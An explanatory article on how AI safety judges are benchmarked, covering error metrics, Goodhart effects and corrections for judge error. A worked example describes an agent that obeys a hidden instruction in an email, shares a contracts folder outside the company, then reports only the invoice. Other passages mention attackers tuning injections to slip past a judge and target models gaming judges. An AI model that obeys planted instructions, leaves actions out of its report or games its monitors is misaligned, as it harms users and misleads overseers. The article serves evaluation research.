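# Safety-judge benchmarks and real-world safety: how far rankings agree across judge models, observation formats and settings

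## What safety judges do and what their leaderboards rank

A safety judge is a model or trained classifier that labels another system's output or actions as safe or unsafe. The system being judged, called the target model, may be a chatbot or an agent, which carries out tasks by clicking, typing and calling software tools. Developers use judges to score models on safety benchmarks and to grade the attacks in automated red-teaming, the practice of trying to provoke a model into misbehaving. They also use judges as guardrails, which check a live system's outputs as they appear. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) write in *Know Thy Judge* that people would ideally do all of this work, but there is now too much of it for them to do.

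Because safety evaluations depend heavily on judges, researchers benchmark the judges too. A safety leaderboard may therefore rank either judges or the models they evaluate, and neither ranking directly measures safety in use.

### Two families of judge

Trained safety classifiers are language models that a developer has fine-tuned to sort text into safe and unsafe, usually with a set list of harm categories. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard belong to this family. Each still has a backbone, the underlying model on which the judge runs, and the recipes differ quite a lot. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) describes three of them:

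- NVIDIA took an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for its Nemotron Safety Guard and tuned it on a partly synthetic, multilingual set of prompts and responses.
- Meta pruned a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, to get Llama Guard 4, then trained it on the data behind earlier Llama Guards plus images and text in more languages.
- OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard on its own open reasoning model, with reinforcement learning on an internal policy-labeling task.

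The other family is the prompted general model. A researcher gives an ordinary large language model (LLM) the case and written instructions, and asks for a verdict. This is called "LLM-as-a-judge", and *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) describes it as the default way to score safety benchmarks, flexible and sensitive to context but expensive at scale. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also attributes its popularity to flexibility, since a researcher can change what counts as unsafe by rewriting the instructions, without training a model. However, the verdict can shift with the wording of the prompt, as *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) notes. The developer of a trained classifier may instead have to retrain it as attack styles change.

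The families overlap. For example, Llama Guard's prompt includes its list of harm categories, so whoever runs it can edit the list.

### One trajectory, from record to verdict

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to forward a caterer's invoice to the accounts department. The agent opens the caterer's email, where someone has planted a line in pale gray type at the bottom telling any automated assistant to share the company's contracts folder with an outside address. The agent shares the folder, removes the outside address one step later, then forwards the invoice and reports that the invoice is on its way. The recorded sequence of observations, reasoning and actions is the agent's trajectory, and a safety judge has to decide whether it was safe.

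That depends partly on the observation format, the form in which the judge receives the case. A judge that gets only the final state sees an invoice in the right inbox and a folder with no outside readers, and will probably pass the run. An action log includes the sharing and the removal but not the planted line, so a judge reading it can't rule out that the manager wanted the folder shared. Screenshots include the line, if the backbone can read pale gray type. An accessibility tree, which describes on-screen elements in text for assistive software, would normally include the line as ordinary text.

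Judges also differ in whether they see the agent's reasoning, which might reveal whether the agent treated the planted line as an instruction. The judge in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the original request, the visible history, the tool arguments and notes on the task's risks, but no hidden reasoning. By contrast, when an agent reasons before acting, *Risky-Bench* (2026) gives its judge an extra instruction to look for gaps between what the agent planned and what it did.

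The judge's instructions matter just as much. The *Risky-Bench* prompt for this kind of attack says that any system notice or administrator's demand inside a tool's output is forged, and that an agent fails if it complies. Without such a warning, a judge might treat the planted line as a legitimate request. Instructions also determine how much of the record the judge assesses. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which tests judges on a set of 1,000 agent trajectories, gave general models a prompt that asks about unsafe actions anywhere in the trajectory. It gave Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard their own standard templates, which ask for an assessment of only the last message, and in the invoice case that message is a harmless note.

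Even with format and instructions fixed, the backbone can change the answer. Two models could receive the same log and the same rules and still split on whether a few seconds of outside access amounts to a disclosure. (People might well split on it too.)

The last step is aggregation, the rule that turns many small judgments into one result. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, a single executed action that breaks a safety criterion makes the whole trajectory unsafe, while proposed or blocked actions don't count. The invoice run is unsafe under that rule, regardless of what the agent undid afterwards, though a rule based on lasting harm might pass it.

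A benchmark then combines the verdicts into a rate. For attacks, this is usually the attack success rate, the share of attempts to elicit harmful output that a judge counts as successful. The rate also depends on which cases are excluded. The same study drops a trajectory from the denominator if any judgment is unresolved and no violation has been found.

Some verdicts don't require a model. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a study of computer-use agents, scores pop-up attacks with a fixed check of whether the agent clicked inside the pop-up. For the other 250 tasks, it uses a prompted judge that returns a verdict, the offending step and an explanation.

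The setting of a judgment consists of the judge's backbone model, observation format, instructions, metric and source of cases. A score describes a judge in one setting, and a leaderboard that gives only the judge's name omits most of that setting.

### What a leaderboard orders

A judge ranking orders judges by how well they match reference labels, which usually come from people. A target ranking orders target models by how safe a judge rates them. Whether either ranking predicts harm in use is a separate question, and probably the one most leaderboard readers care about.

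In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) use separate data to rank judges and to rank models. Their "golden set" contains prompts, responses and trusted labels for testing judges, while their "benchmark" contains only prompts, which the models being compared respond to. The two rankings are easy to confuse when one publication covers both, as *Who Judges the Judges?* does by using a single Chinese benchmark to evaluate model responses and judges.

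A judge can do well on a golden set and still rank target models badly. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2025) explain in *JuStRank* that tests of judges have usually ignored which system wrote each response, so they miss a judge's bias for or against one system. They instead add up a judge's scores for each system and compare the resulting ranking with a human one.

Judge rankings are only indirect evidence of real-world safety. Li and colleagues state that *ATBench* tests whether judges can detect risks in finished trajectories, not how often deployed agents act unsafely. A generator wrote its 1,000 trajectories, 497 of which are unsafe. Live systems have different tasks, different attackers and usually a much lower base rate (the share of cases that are unsafe). The harm also depends on things the trajectory doesn't record, such as whether somebody notices in time. Once developers start choosing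 or training models by a judge's score, the score may also stop tracking safety, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

### Counting a judge's errors

The table compares two invented judges on the same 100 trajectories, 20 of which the reference labels mark as unsafe. The top four rows show each judge's confusion matrix, which counts every combination of label and verdict. "Unsafe" is the positive class, so a true positive is an unsafe trajectory that the judge flags.

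| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and flagged (true positives) | 18 | 8 |
| Unsafe but passed (false negatives) | 2 | 12 |
| Safe but flagged (false positives) | 12 | 2 |
| Safe and passed (true negatives) | 68 | 78 |
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.63 | 0.46 |

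Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels. Both judges score 0.86 on the 100 trajectories, but Judge A misses 2 unsafe trajectories and raises 12 false alarms, while Judge B misses 12 and raises 2. Someone guarding a payments system would want A, and someone whose users give up whenever the agent halts for no reason might prefer B, but they couldn't distinguish the two judges by accuracy alone. A judge that passed every trajectory, and so caught nothing unsafe, would still score 0.80.

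Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of unsafe cases that a judge flags. Judge A flags 18 of 20. Specificity is the share of safe cases that a judge passes, which is 68 of 80 for Judge A. Some papers instead report the false negative rate, which is one minus recall, and the false positive rate, which is one minus specificity. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are unsafe, here 18 of 30. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives, so it doesn't count safe cases that the judge correctly passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity.

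Precision and F1 change with the base rate even when the judge stays the same. Suppose Judge A keeps its recall and specificity but gets 10,000 trajectories, of which 100 are unsafe. It flags 90 of the unsafe ones and 1,485 of the safe ones. Precision falls from 0.60 to about 0.06, and F1 from 0.72 to 0.11. Balanced accuracy stays the same, which is one of the reasons Collot and colleagues recommend it for choosing judges. They add that a judge with higher balanced accuracy can still have lower precision, as Judge A does in the table, and that a safety team may care most about recall.

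Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters after removing the agreement expected by chance. The reference labels mark 20% of the cases as unsafe and Judge A flags 30%. Two raters who handed out verdicts at random at those rates would both choose "unsafe" 6% of the time and both choose "safe" 56% of the time, so they would agree on 62% of cases. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement:

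(0.86 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.63

For Judge B, chance agreement is 0.74 and kappa is 0.46. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of exactly zero. Correcting for chance is useful because agreement on the negatives dominates raw agreement when positives are rare, as Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) explain for medical tests in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*.

Collot and colleagues object to choosing judges by kappa. They argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant if the labels are the truth, and that the correction can push kappa toward zero when one class is rare. This seems right if the labels are the truth, but they are often just other people's verdicts. In the test set that Eiras and colleagues use, for example, each label is the majority vote of three annotators. In such cases, a measure that treats both the judge and the annotators as fallible raters has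 some merit.

### From errors to rankings

A judge's errors carry over into any target ranking made with it. If a target model truly acts unsafely in a share x of cases, the judge will report, on average,

recall × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

Collot and colleagues show that the difference a judge measures between two target models is the true difference multiplied by recall + specificity − 1. This factor, known as Youden's J, is 0.75 for Judge A and 0.375 for Judge B.

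Suppose one target model is unsafe in 10% of cases and another in 30%. Judge A will report about 22.5% and 37.5%, and Judge B about 6% and 14%. Both judges rank the models correctly, but Judge A's rate for the safer model (22.5%) is higher than Judge B's rate for the riskier one (14%), so rates from different judges aren't comparable.

Even the order is reliable only if the judge errs at the same rates on every target model, an assumption Collot and colleagues list among their limitations. If the safer model often discusses dangers at length, and Judge A therefore flags 35% of its safe trajectories instead of 15%, its reported unsafe rate rises to 40.5% and it ranks below the riskier model.

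A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for identical order. If five target models rank P, Q, R, S, T by human labels, safest first, and Q, R, P, S, T according to a judge, then eight of the ten pairs of models are in the same order on both lists and two (P with Q, and P with R) are reversed. Kendall's tau is the number of matching pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which here gives (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6.

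Spearman's rho correlates the ranks, so it depends on how far each model moved. P moved two places and Q and R moved one each, so the squares of the moves add up to 6. With n models and no ties, rho is 1 − (6 × that sum)/(n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. If the judge had instead swapped P with Q and S with T, tau would still be 0.6, but rho would be 0.8 because no model would have moved more than one place.

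Neither tau nor rho depends on whether the disagreement is at the top or the bottom of the list. In the example, the safest model fell to third, so anyone using the ranking to pick the safest model would have chosen the wrong one. If T had instead moved up to third and the other models had kept their order, tau and rho would have been the same, but the pick would have been right.

Tau also changes in larger steps when fewer models are ranked. Reversing one pair lowers it by 0.2 among five models, compared with a little under 0.06 among nine models, which make 36 pairs.

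*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares LLM judges with human votes, using kappa to measure agreement on single verdicts and tau to measure agreement on the order of nine systems. The two measures can diverge. A judge whose mistakes are spread evenly across the target models may have a low kappa and still rank them correctly. If a judge makes only a few mistakes but all of them are on one model, kappa can stay high while that model drops several places on a close leaderboard.

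## Theory: how a judge's score can part from safety

Goodhart's law concerns what happens to a score after people start using it, but a judge's mistakes can make its scores misrepresent safety even before then.

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any regularity economists find in their data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know a later, shorter version, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

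### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Neither wording explains why the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms that can cause it. They distinguish the goal, what somebody wants, from the proxy, what they can measure. Here the goal is a target model that behaves safely, and the proxy is a low flagged rate, meaning the judge flags a small share of the model's cases.

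Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus random error, because picking the best score also favors errors that improved the score. A developer who releases whichever of 30 model versions has the lowest flagged rate should expect it to be less safe than its score suggests, even if the judge is unbiased.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the range where people checked it but stops tracking it outside that range. Suppose a judge matches human labels well on agents that take ten or twenty steps per task. A developer who minimizes the flagged rate may end up with an agent that takes three hundred tiny steps, none of them alarming on its own. Manheim and Garrabrant give two possible reasons for this. The relationship between proxy and goal may always have been more complicated than the early data could show, or it may change past some point, for instance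 once a trajectory is longer than the judge's backbone model can process.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes a feature that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Safe answers often carry a warning, so a judge may treat warnings as a sign of safety. If the developer then instructs the target model to open every answer with a warning, the judge flags fewer answers, even though the rest of each answer is as harmful as before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models that predict human ratings, gives a similar example in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but selecting for length can produce longer answers that are no better.

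Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with aims of its own. An attacker who knows which judge a system uses can test planted instructions against a copy of that judge until one gets through. The second party may also be someone responding to a reward, such as a contractor whose fee depends on "safe" verdicts. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, where the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A capable target model could also be the second party. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out adversarial Goodhart because its models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

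Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only that a person or machine select among existing options by score. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, and adversarial Goodhart requires another agent.

Measurement error can separate a judge's score from safety even when nobody has selected or tuned the models. A judge might miss half of all harm, and if it misses more in one model than in another, it can reverse their ranking. More human labels can repair this error, at least in principle, but they don't end the Goodhart problem, because a developer who goes on selecting by the corrected score will create a new gap between score and safety.

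### How much of a lead is luck

Regressional Goodhart is the one variant with a simple formula. Suppose a leaderboard scores target models by the percentage of cases that a judge passes, and each model's distance from the average score is a true difference plus an independent error. The variance of the observed distances is then the true variance plus the error variance.

The best straight-line prediction of the true difference from the observed one has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the observed distances. Since the error is independent of the true difference, that covariance is just the true variance. So

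expected true lead = observed lead × true variance / (true variance + error variance)

If both parts follow a normal distribution, this is the exact expected value.

If the true differences between models have a standard deviation of 3 points and the errors have one of 3.4 points, the variances are 9 and 11.56, and true differences account for 9/20.56, or 0.44, of the variance in scores. A model that scores 5 points above the average therefore has an expected true lead of about 2.2 points. An error of 3.4 points isn't unusual, since chance alone produces roughly that much when a judge flags 30% of 180 cases.

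The lead over the runner-up shrinks by the same factor. If the second model is 3 points above the average, its 2-point gap to the leader shrinks to 0.9 points, and the probability that the leader is safer is only about 61%.

Shrinkage can also change the order when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a third model scores 4 points above the average, but the developer tested it on more cases, so its error has a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. Its expected true lead over the average is 4 × 9/11.25, or 3.2 points, which makes it a better choice than the model in first place.

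*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with agents that are part of the world they act in, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat ("just use Bayes!"). Manheim and Garrabrant say it can't be avoided. Both claims seem right, because Bayesian shrinkage gives a developer a realistic expectation for the top-scoring model but can't show which models scored well by luck.

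The formula also has limits. Testing more cases reduces sampling error but not a judge's bias toward one model's style. The assumption of a normal distribution matters too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* studies the same setup, in which a score is the goal plus an error, with different error distributions. Goodhart's law is very weak when the error is normal. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal (the error has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail), a higher score among the top scores goes with a lower value of the goal.

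Occasional breakdowns could have a similar effect on a safety leaderboard. If a judge counts any output it can't read as safe, and one target model in fifty answers mostly in a format the judge can't read, that model will rank at or near the top however it behaves. Multiplying every lead by 0.44 wouldn't change its rank.

### How the base rate picks the best judge

Judge rankings have a weakness that has nothing to do with selection. A judge that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the base rate b, because a share b of everything it flags is unsafe. Its F1 follows from those two numbers:

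F1 = 2 × 1 × b / (1 + b) = 2b/(1 + b)

A judge that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.02 when 1% of records are unsafe, 0.33 when 20% are, and 0.67 when 50% are. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated that it would score 0.690 on R-Judge, a benchmark of agent records.

A judge that can't tell safe cases from unsafe ones maximizes its expected F1 by flagging everything. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove this for all such classifiers in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. Suppose a of the cases are unsafe, the base rate is b, and the judge flags c cases at random. It will catch c × b unsafe cases on average. The denominator of F1 (twice the true positives, plus the false positives and false negatives) always equals a + c, so expected F1 is 2cb/(a + c), which rises with every extra flag. At a base rate of 50%, a judge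 that flags cases by coin toss scores about 0.50 on average.

Lipton and colleagues also show how a judge with some insight maximizes F1. If it assigns each case an accurate probability of being unsafe, it should flag every case whose probability is at least half the best achievable F1. If the best achievable F1 is 0.8, the threshold is 40%. If harm is rarer or harder to spot and the best achievable F1 is 0.2, the threshold is 10%. A developer who tunes a judge for F1 on one collection therefore builds that collection's base rate and difficulty into the judge's threshold, and may get a judge that flags even cases that are very likely safe.

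The base rate can also reverse the ranking of two competent judges. The next table compares two more invented judges, each with fixed recall and specificity.

| | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| F1 at a base rate of 50% | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| F1 at a base rate of 1% | 0.08 | 0.38 |

In terms of the base rate, F1 equals

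2 × recall × b / (b × (1 + recall) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

As b falls, the false alarms in the last term outweigh the other terms, and Judge C raises ten times as many false alarms per safe case as the other judge. The two judges tie at a base rate of about 38%. A benchmark with a balanced set of cases will therefore rank C first, while a live system where harm is rare would rank it second.

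Collot and colleagues found this kind of conflict between two real judges at Meta. On a golden set with 8.3% violations, the judge with fewer false alarms scored higher on F1 and accuracy, while the judge that caught more violations (a recall of 0.76 against 0.57) scored higher on balanced accuracy. They consider the second judge the correct choice because their aim is to compare target models. In 100,000 simulated contests, each with three judges and five target models, choosing by balanced accuracy picked the judge that best ranked the models in 75% of contests, compared with 62% for F1. The simulation was rather artificial because it drew recall and false positive rates at random between 0 and 1, which made about half of the judges worse than guessing.

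For a guardrail, the advice is less convincing. Out of 10,000 cases at a base rate of 1%, Judge C catches 20 more unsafe cases than Judge D but raises 1,782 more false alarms, or about 89 for each extra catch. At a base rate of 50%, it raises only 0.9 more false alarms for each extra catch. Balanced accuracy puts C slightly ahead at both base rates, but whether 89 false alarms are acceptable for one extra catch depends on what the system does. It might be fine to review 89 harmless bank transfers to stop one theft, but probably not to interrupt 89 harmless conversations to stop one rude joke.

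### Working back to the true rate

The formula for the rate that a judge reports also works in reverse, so a reader can use it to correct a flagged rate. With q for the flagged rate and b now for the share of a target model's cases that are truly unsafe, the formula is

q = recall × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)

The first term is harm that the judge catches and the second is false alarms. Solving for b gives

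b = (q + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator is Youden's J. Judge A, with recall of 0.90 and specificity of 0.85, flagged 22.5% of the cases from a model that was truly unsafe in 10%, and the estimator recovers the 10%: (0.225 − 0.15)/0.75 = 0.10. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the judge has to be better than random, meaning that its recall must be higher than its false positive rate.

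Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the estimator to LLM judges and work out which way the uncorrected rate errs. Translated to safety, a judge overstates harm when the true rate is below

(1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − recall))

and understates it above that point. The turning point is 60% for Judge A and 4% for Judge B, whose recall is 0.40 and specificity 0.975. Almost any target model will therefore look worse than it is when Judge A scores it, and a model that is unsafe in more than 4% of cases will look better than it is when Judge B does.

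Precision offers another route. There are two ways to calculate the share of cases that are both unsafe and flagged, q × precision and recall × b. Setting them equal gives

b = q × precision / recall

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, advises researchers to multiply the attack success rate by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but doesn't account for harm the judge missed. Suppose a judge flags 20% of a model's responses, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3. Multiplying by precision gives 18%, but the true rate is 60%. Gao acknowledges this limitation for prompted judges, one of which had a recall of 0.06, and recommends the correction mainly for a classifier that rarely misses harm.

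Precision also transfers poorly between collections because it depends on the base rate of the labeled set. Judge C has a precision of 0.82 on a set where half the cases are unsafe. Suppose 10% of a target model's cases are unsafe and the judge flags 27%. Multiplying 27% by 0.82 gives an estimated unsafe rate of 22%, and dividing that by recall gives 25%. The Rogan-Gladen estimator gives the correct 10% because it doesn't use precision.

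Even a good estimator reveals little when the flagged rate is zero, because a perfectly safe system would produce that result and so would a judge that can't recognize the harm. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges in live transaction agents, concludes that without human labels, a reported rate of 0% sets no upper limit on the true rate. If labels show that a judge has a recall of 0.2 on the relevant kind of harm, and it flags none of 1,000 cases, the underlying flagged rate is probably below 0.3% and the true rate below 1.5%. The recall and the flagged rate must be measured over the same unit, however. The study warns against combining a recall measured over patterns of failure with a flagged rate measured over single turns of conversation.

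### What a correction costs in human labels

Nobody knows a judge's recall and specificity exactly. Researchers estimate them from a calibration set, a collection of cases with both a human label and a verdict from the judge. Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. In safety terms, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + b² × recall × (1 − recall)/m₁ + (1 − b)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀] / J²

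where n is the number of cases that only the judge has seen, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe cases in the calibration set. Judging more cases shrinks only the first term. Dividing by J² also makes weak judges expensive: all else equal, halving J quadruples the variance.

The main alternative is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which doesn't require estimating the judge's recall and specificity. A researcher has people label a random sample of cases, then measures the difference between the judge's flagged rate and the human rate on that sample. If the judge flags 24% of the sample and people mark 11% as unsafe, the judge's rate is 13 points too high, so a flagged rate of 22.5% on the full set is corrected to 9.5%. PPI++ refines this by starting from the human rate on the sample and adding a fraction of the judge's full-set rate minus its sample rate, with the fraction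 chosen to minimize the estimate's variance.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a strictly smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples. The table below uses the paper's formulas to compare the methods on one example. It assumes a target model that is unsafe in 10% of cases, 10,000 trajectories scored by Judge A, and human labels for 200 further trajectories chosen at random.

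| Method | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| The 200 human labels alone | 10% ± 4.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen estimator | 10% ± 6.6 points |
| PPI | 10% ± 5.1 points |
| PPI++ | 10% ± 3.5 points |

Under two of the three corrections, adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts gives a worse estimate than using the 200 human labels alone. The Rogan-Gladen estimator is one of these two. PPI++ gains a little from the judge, but scoring a million trajectories instead of 10,000 would hardly improve it further.

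Lee and colleagues derive when the Rogan-Gladen estimator beats human labels alone for the same labeling budget. By their condition, a judge whose recall and specificity are equal needs about 85% on both if half the cases are unsafe, about 93% if a tenth are, and about 99% if one in a hundred is. Safety testing often concerns rare failures, so this is a demanding standard. None of the seven LLM judges they tried met it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. (GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.)

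The Rogan-Gladen estimator allows the labeled cases to have a different base rate from the rest, an advantage the table does not show. PPI requires both sets to come from the same population. The Rogan-Gladen estimator requires only that the judge's error rate on unsafe cases be the same in both sets, and likewise its error rate on safe cases. A developer can therefore label a deliberately large number of unsafe cases, or reuse one calibration set for years. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues that changed only the calibration set's base rate, the Rogan-Gladen estimator was the only one of the five compared that stayed unbiased.

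Both approaches treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. A corrected rate estimates the rate those annotators would have found if they had labeled every case, so it leaves out any kind of harm they overlook.

Some developers need a decision rather than an estimate, such as whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate at which the judge flags failures, then lower this second limit to allow for uncertainty about the judge. They aim to keep the risk of certifying an unsafe model no higher than a chosen level, such as 5%.

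Suppose the limit is 5% and a developer uses Judge A, calibrated on 20 unsafe and 180 safe cases. Judge A would flag 18.75% of the cases from a model exactly at the limit. With 10,000 judged cases, the allowance for uncertainty lowers the pass mark to about 14.5%. But Judge A flags 15% of safe cases, so even a model that never acted unsafely would fail more often than not. To certify any model, the developer would need a judge that flags fewer safe cases, or many more labels. Feng and colleagues also found that every practical method they tested fell short of an ideal test that knows the judge's error rates exactly.

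### When the judge errs differently on each target model

Reusing one calibration set saves a lot of labeling, but it relies on the same assumption as any target ranking, that the judge errs at equal rates on every model. Unequal recall can reverse a ranking just as unequal specificity can. Suppose one model acts unsafely in 10% of cases and another in 14%. The judge's specificity is 0.98 for both. Its recall is 0.9 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, perhaps because the second model's harmful steps are inside long scripts. The flagged rates are

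0.9 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 10.8%

0.6 × 0.14 + 0.02 × 0.86 = 10.1%

The riskier model now looks safer. Nobody selected or trained anything by the score, so this is plain measurement error.

Applying the same correction to both models doesn't restore their true order. If the developer calibrates on a mixture of both models' outputs and gets an average recall of 0.75, the Rogan-Gladen estimator turns the two rates into 12.1% and 11.1%. The riskier model's false lead grows from 0.7 to 0.9 points because the correction divides every difference by J, including differences that come from the judge. With a separate recall for each model, the estimator returns the true rates of 10% and 14%.

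Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that this problem undermines many comparisons of attack success rates. They cite a jailbreak study in which judges often mistook a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for harm, an error that was rare on other models. Judge errors can also depend on the attack method. Some attacks append strings of nonsense that may push a model into confused answers, which common judges sometimes count as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want papers to report judge performance separately for each target model and each attack method.

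*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction can fail badly on real data. The judge assessed whether answers to academic questions were correct rather than safe, but the algebra is the same. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was close to useless on Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) and somewhat better on Qwen's (J = 0.38). Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a shared Rogan-Gladen correction widened the deficit to 33 points (95% interval: 19 to 49).

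Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the Rogan-Gladen interval became too wide to be useful (−64 to +53 points). PPI++, which requires labels from each model anyway, got the direction of the gap right but overestimated its size, at 14.9 points.

Fiedler proposes comparing J across target models before sharing a calibration set between them. A clear difference, as in the biology case, means that sharing isn't defensible, but finding no clear difference is weaker evidence that it is. On math questions, where the two models were almost exactly tied, the difference in J was statistically compatible with zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval excluded a tie.

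J can be identical for two systems even when the judge's errors create a false gap between them, as an example from Chouldechova and colleagues shows. Both systems have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply a recall of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second, so J is 0.60 for both. A shared correction based on the average error rates would give 38% and 62%, widening the false gap from 14 points to 23. To catch this, a developer has to compare recall and specificity separately for each target model, which requires human labels for every model on the leaderboard.

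## Experiments that change the judge's model and what it sees

The corrections in the previous section assume that a judge's recall and specificity are fixed, but both can change with the judge's underlying model or the observation format. Measuring either effect requires changing only the model or only the format, while keeping the cases, labels and instructions the same. Several studies do this for the model. The best-controlled experiments on format concern side effects and procedural faults rather than safety.

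### Six backbones on phone-agent trajectories

*OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MobileRisk, a set of 204 recorded trajectories of agents using Android phones. An agent running on GPT-4o carried out written instructions, then student annotators completed or repaired the recordings, labeled each one and marked the first unsafe step. Half of the trajectories are unsafe, and 51 of the 102 safe ones are corrected versions of unsafe trajectories. These test whether a judge flags anything that merely resembles a violation. Two annotators independently labeled a random fifth of the set, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.78.

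Six backbones served as judges, each in three ways:

- For the step score, the judge assesses each action along with the screens before and after it. It gets full marks if the first step it flags is the one the annotators marked, two-thirds if it is one step off, one-third if it is two steps off, and nothing beyond that.
- With consecutive windows, the judge assesses blocks of five steps. The trajectory counts as unsafe if the judge flags any block.
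- With sampled steps, the judge gets five steps spread evenly from start to finish and returns one verdict.

The table gives the published results for the judges working alone, in percent.

| Backbone | Format | Step score | Accuracy, consecutive | F1, consecutive | Accuracy, sampled | F1, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Screenshots | 23.5 | 60.8 | 56.0 | 56.9 | 40.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Screenshots | 24.6 | 60.2 | 57.1 | 61.1 | 59.7 |
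| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshots | 19.6 | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.3 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | Screenshots | 12.5 | 57.8 | 36.8 | 56.9 | 33.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Accessibility tree | 27.3 | 57.4 | 56.3 | 51.0 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Screenshots | 25.9 | 56.4 | 54.8 | 56.9 | 48.2 |

GPT-4o has the highest accuracy on consecutive windows but is only fourth on F1. Of the 15 pairs of backbones, accuracy and F1 put 10 in the same order and 5 in reverse, so Kendall's tau is 0.33. Between consecutive-window accuracy and the step score, 6 pairs match and 9 are reversed, for a tau of −0.20. (These taus are calculations from the published table, as are the counts of catches and false alarms below.)

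The counts of caught trajectories and false alarms explain much of the disagreement between accuracy and F1. GPT-4o's two scores imply that it caught 51 of the 102 unsafe trajectories and raised 29 false alarms, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught 56 and raised 39. Claude's five extra catches and ten extra false alarms give it lower accuracy than GPT-4o but a slightly higher F1. GPT-4o mini caught only 25 and raised 9 false alarms, so it ranks fourth on accuracy but last by a wide margin on F1.

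Because half the cases are unsafe, accuracy here equals balanced accuracy. None of the six judges would be much use for comparing target models, because Youden's J ranges from 0.13 for Qwen2.5-VL to 0.22 for GPT-4o. At those values, a true difference of 20 points between two target models would be measured as a difference of between 2.5 and 4.3 points.

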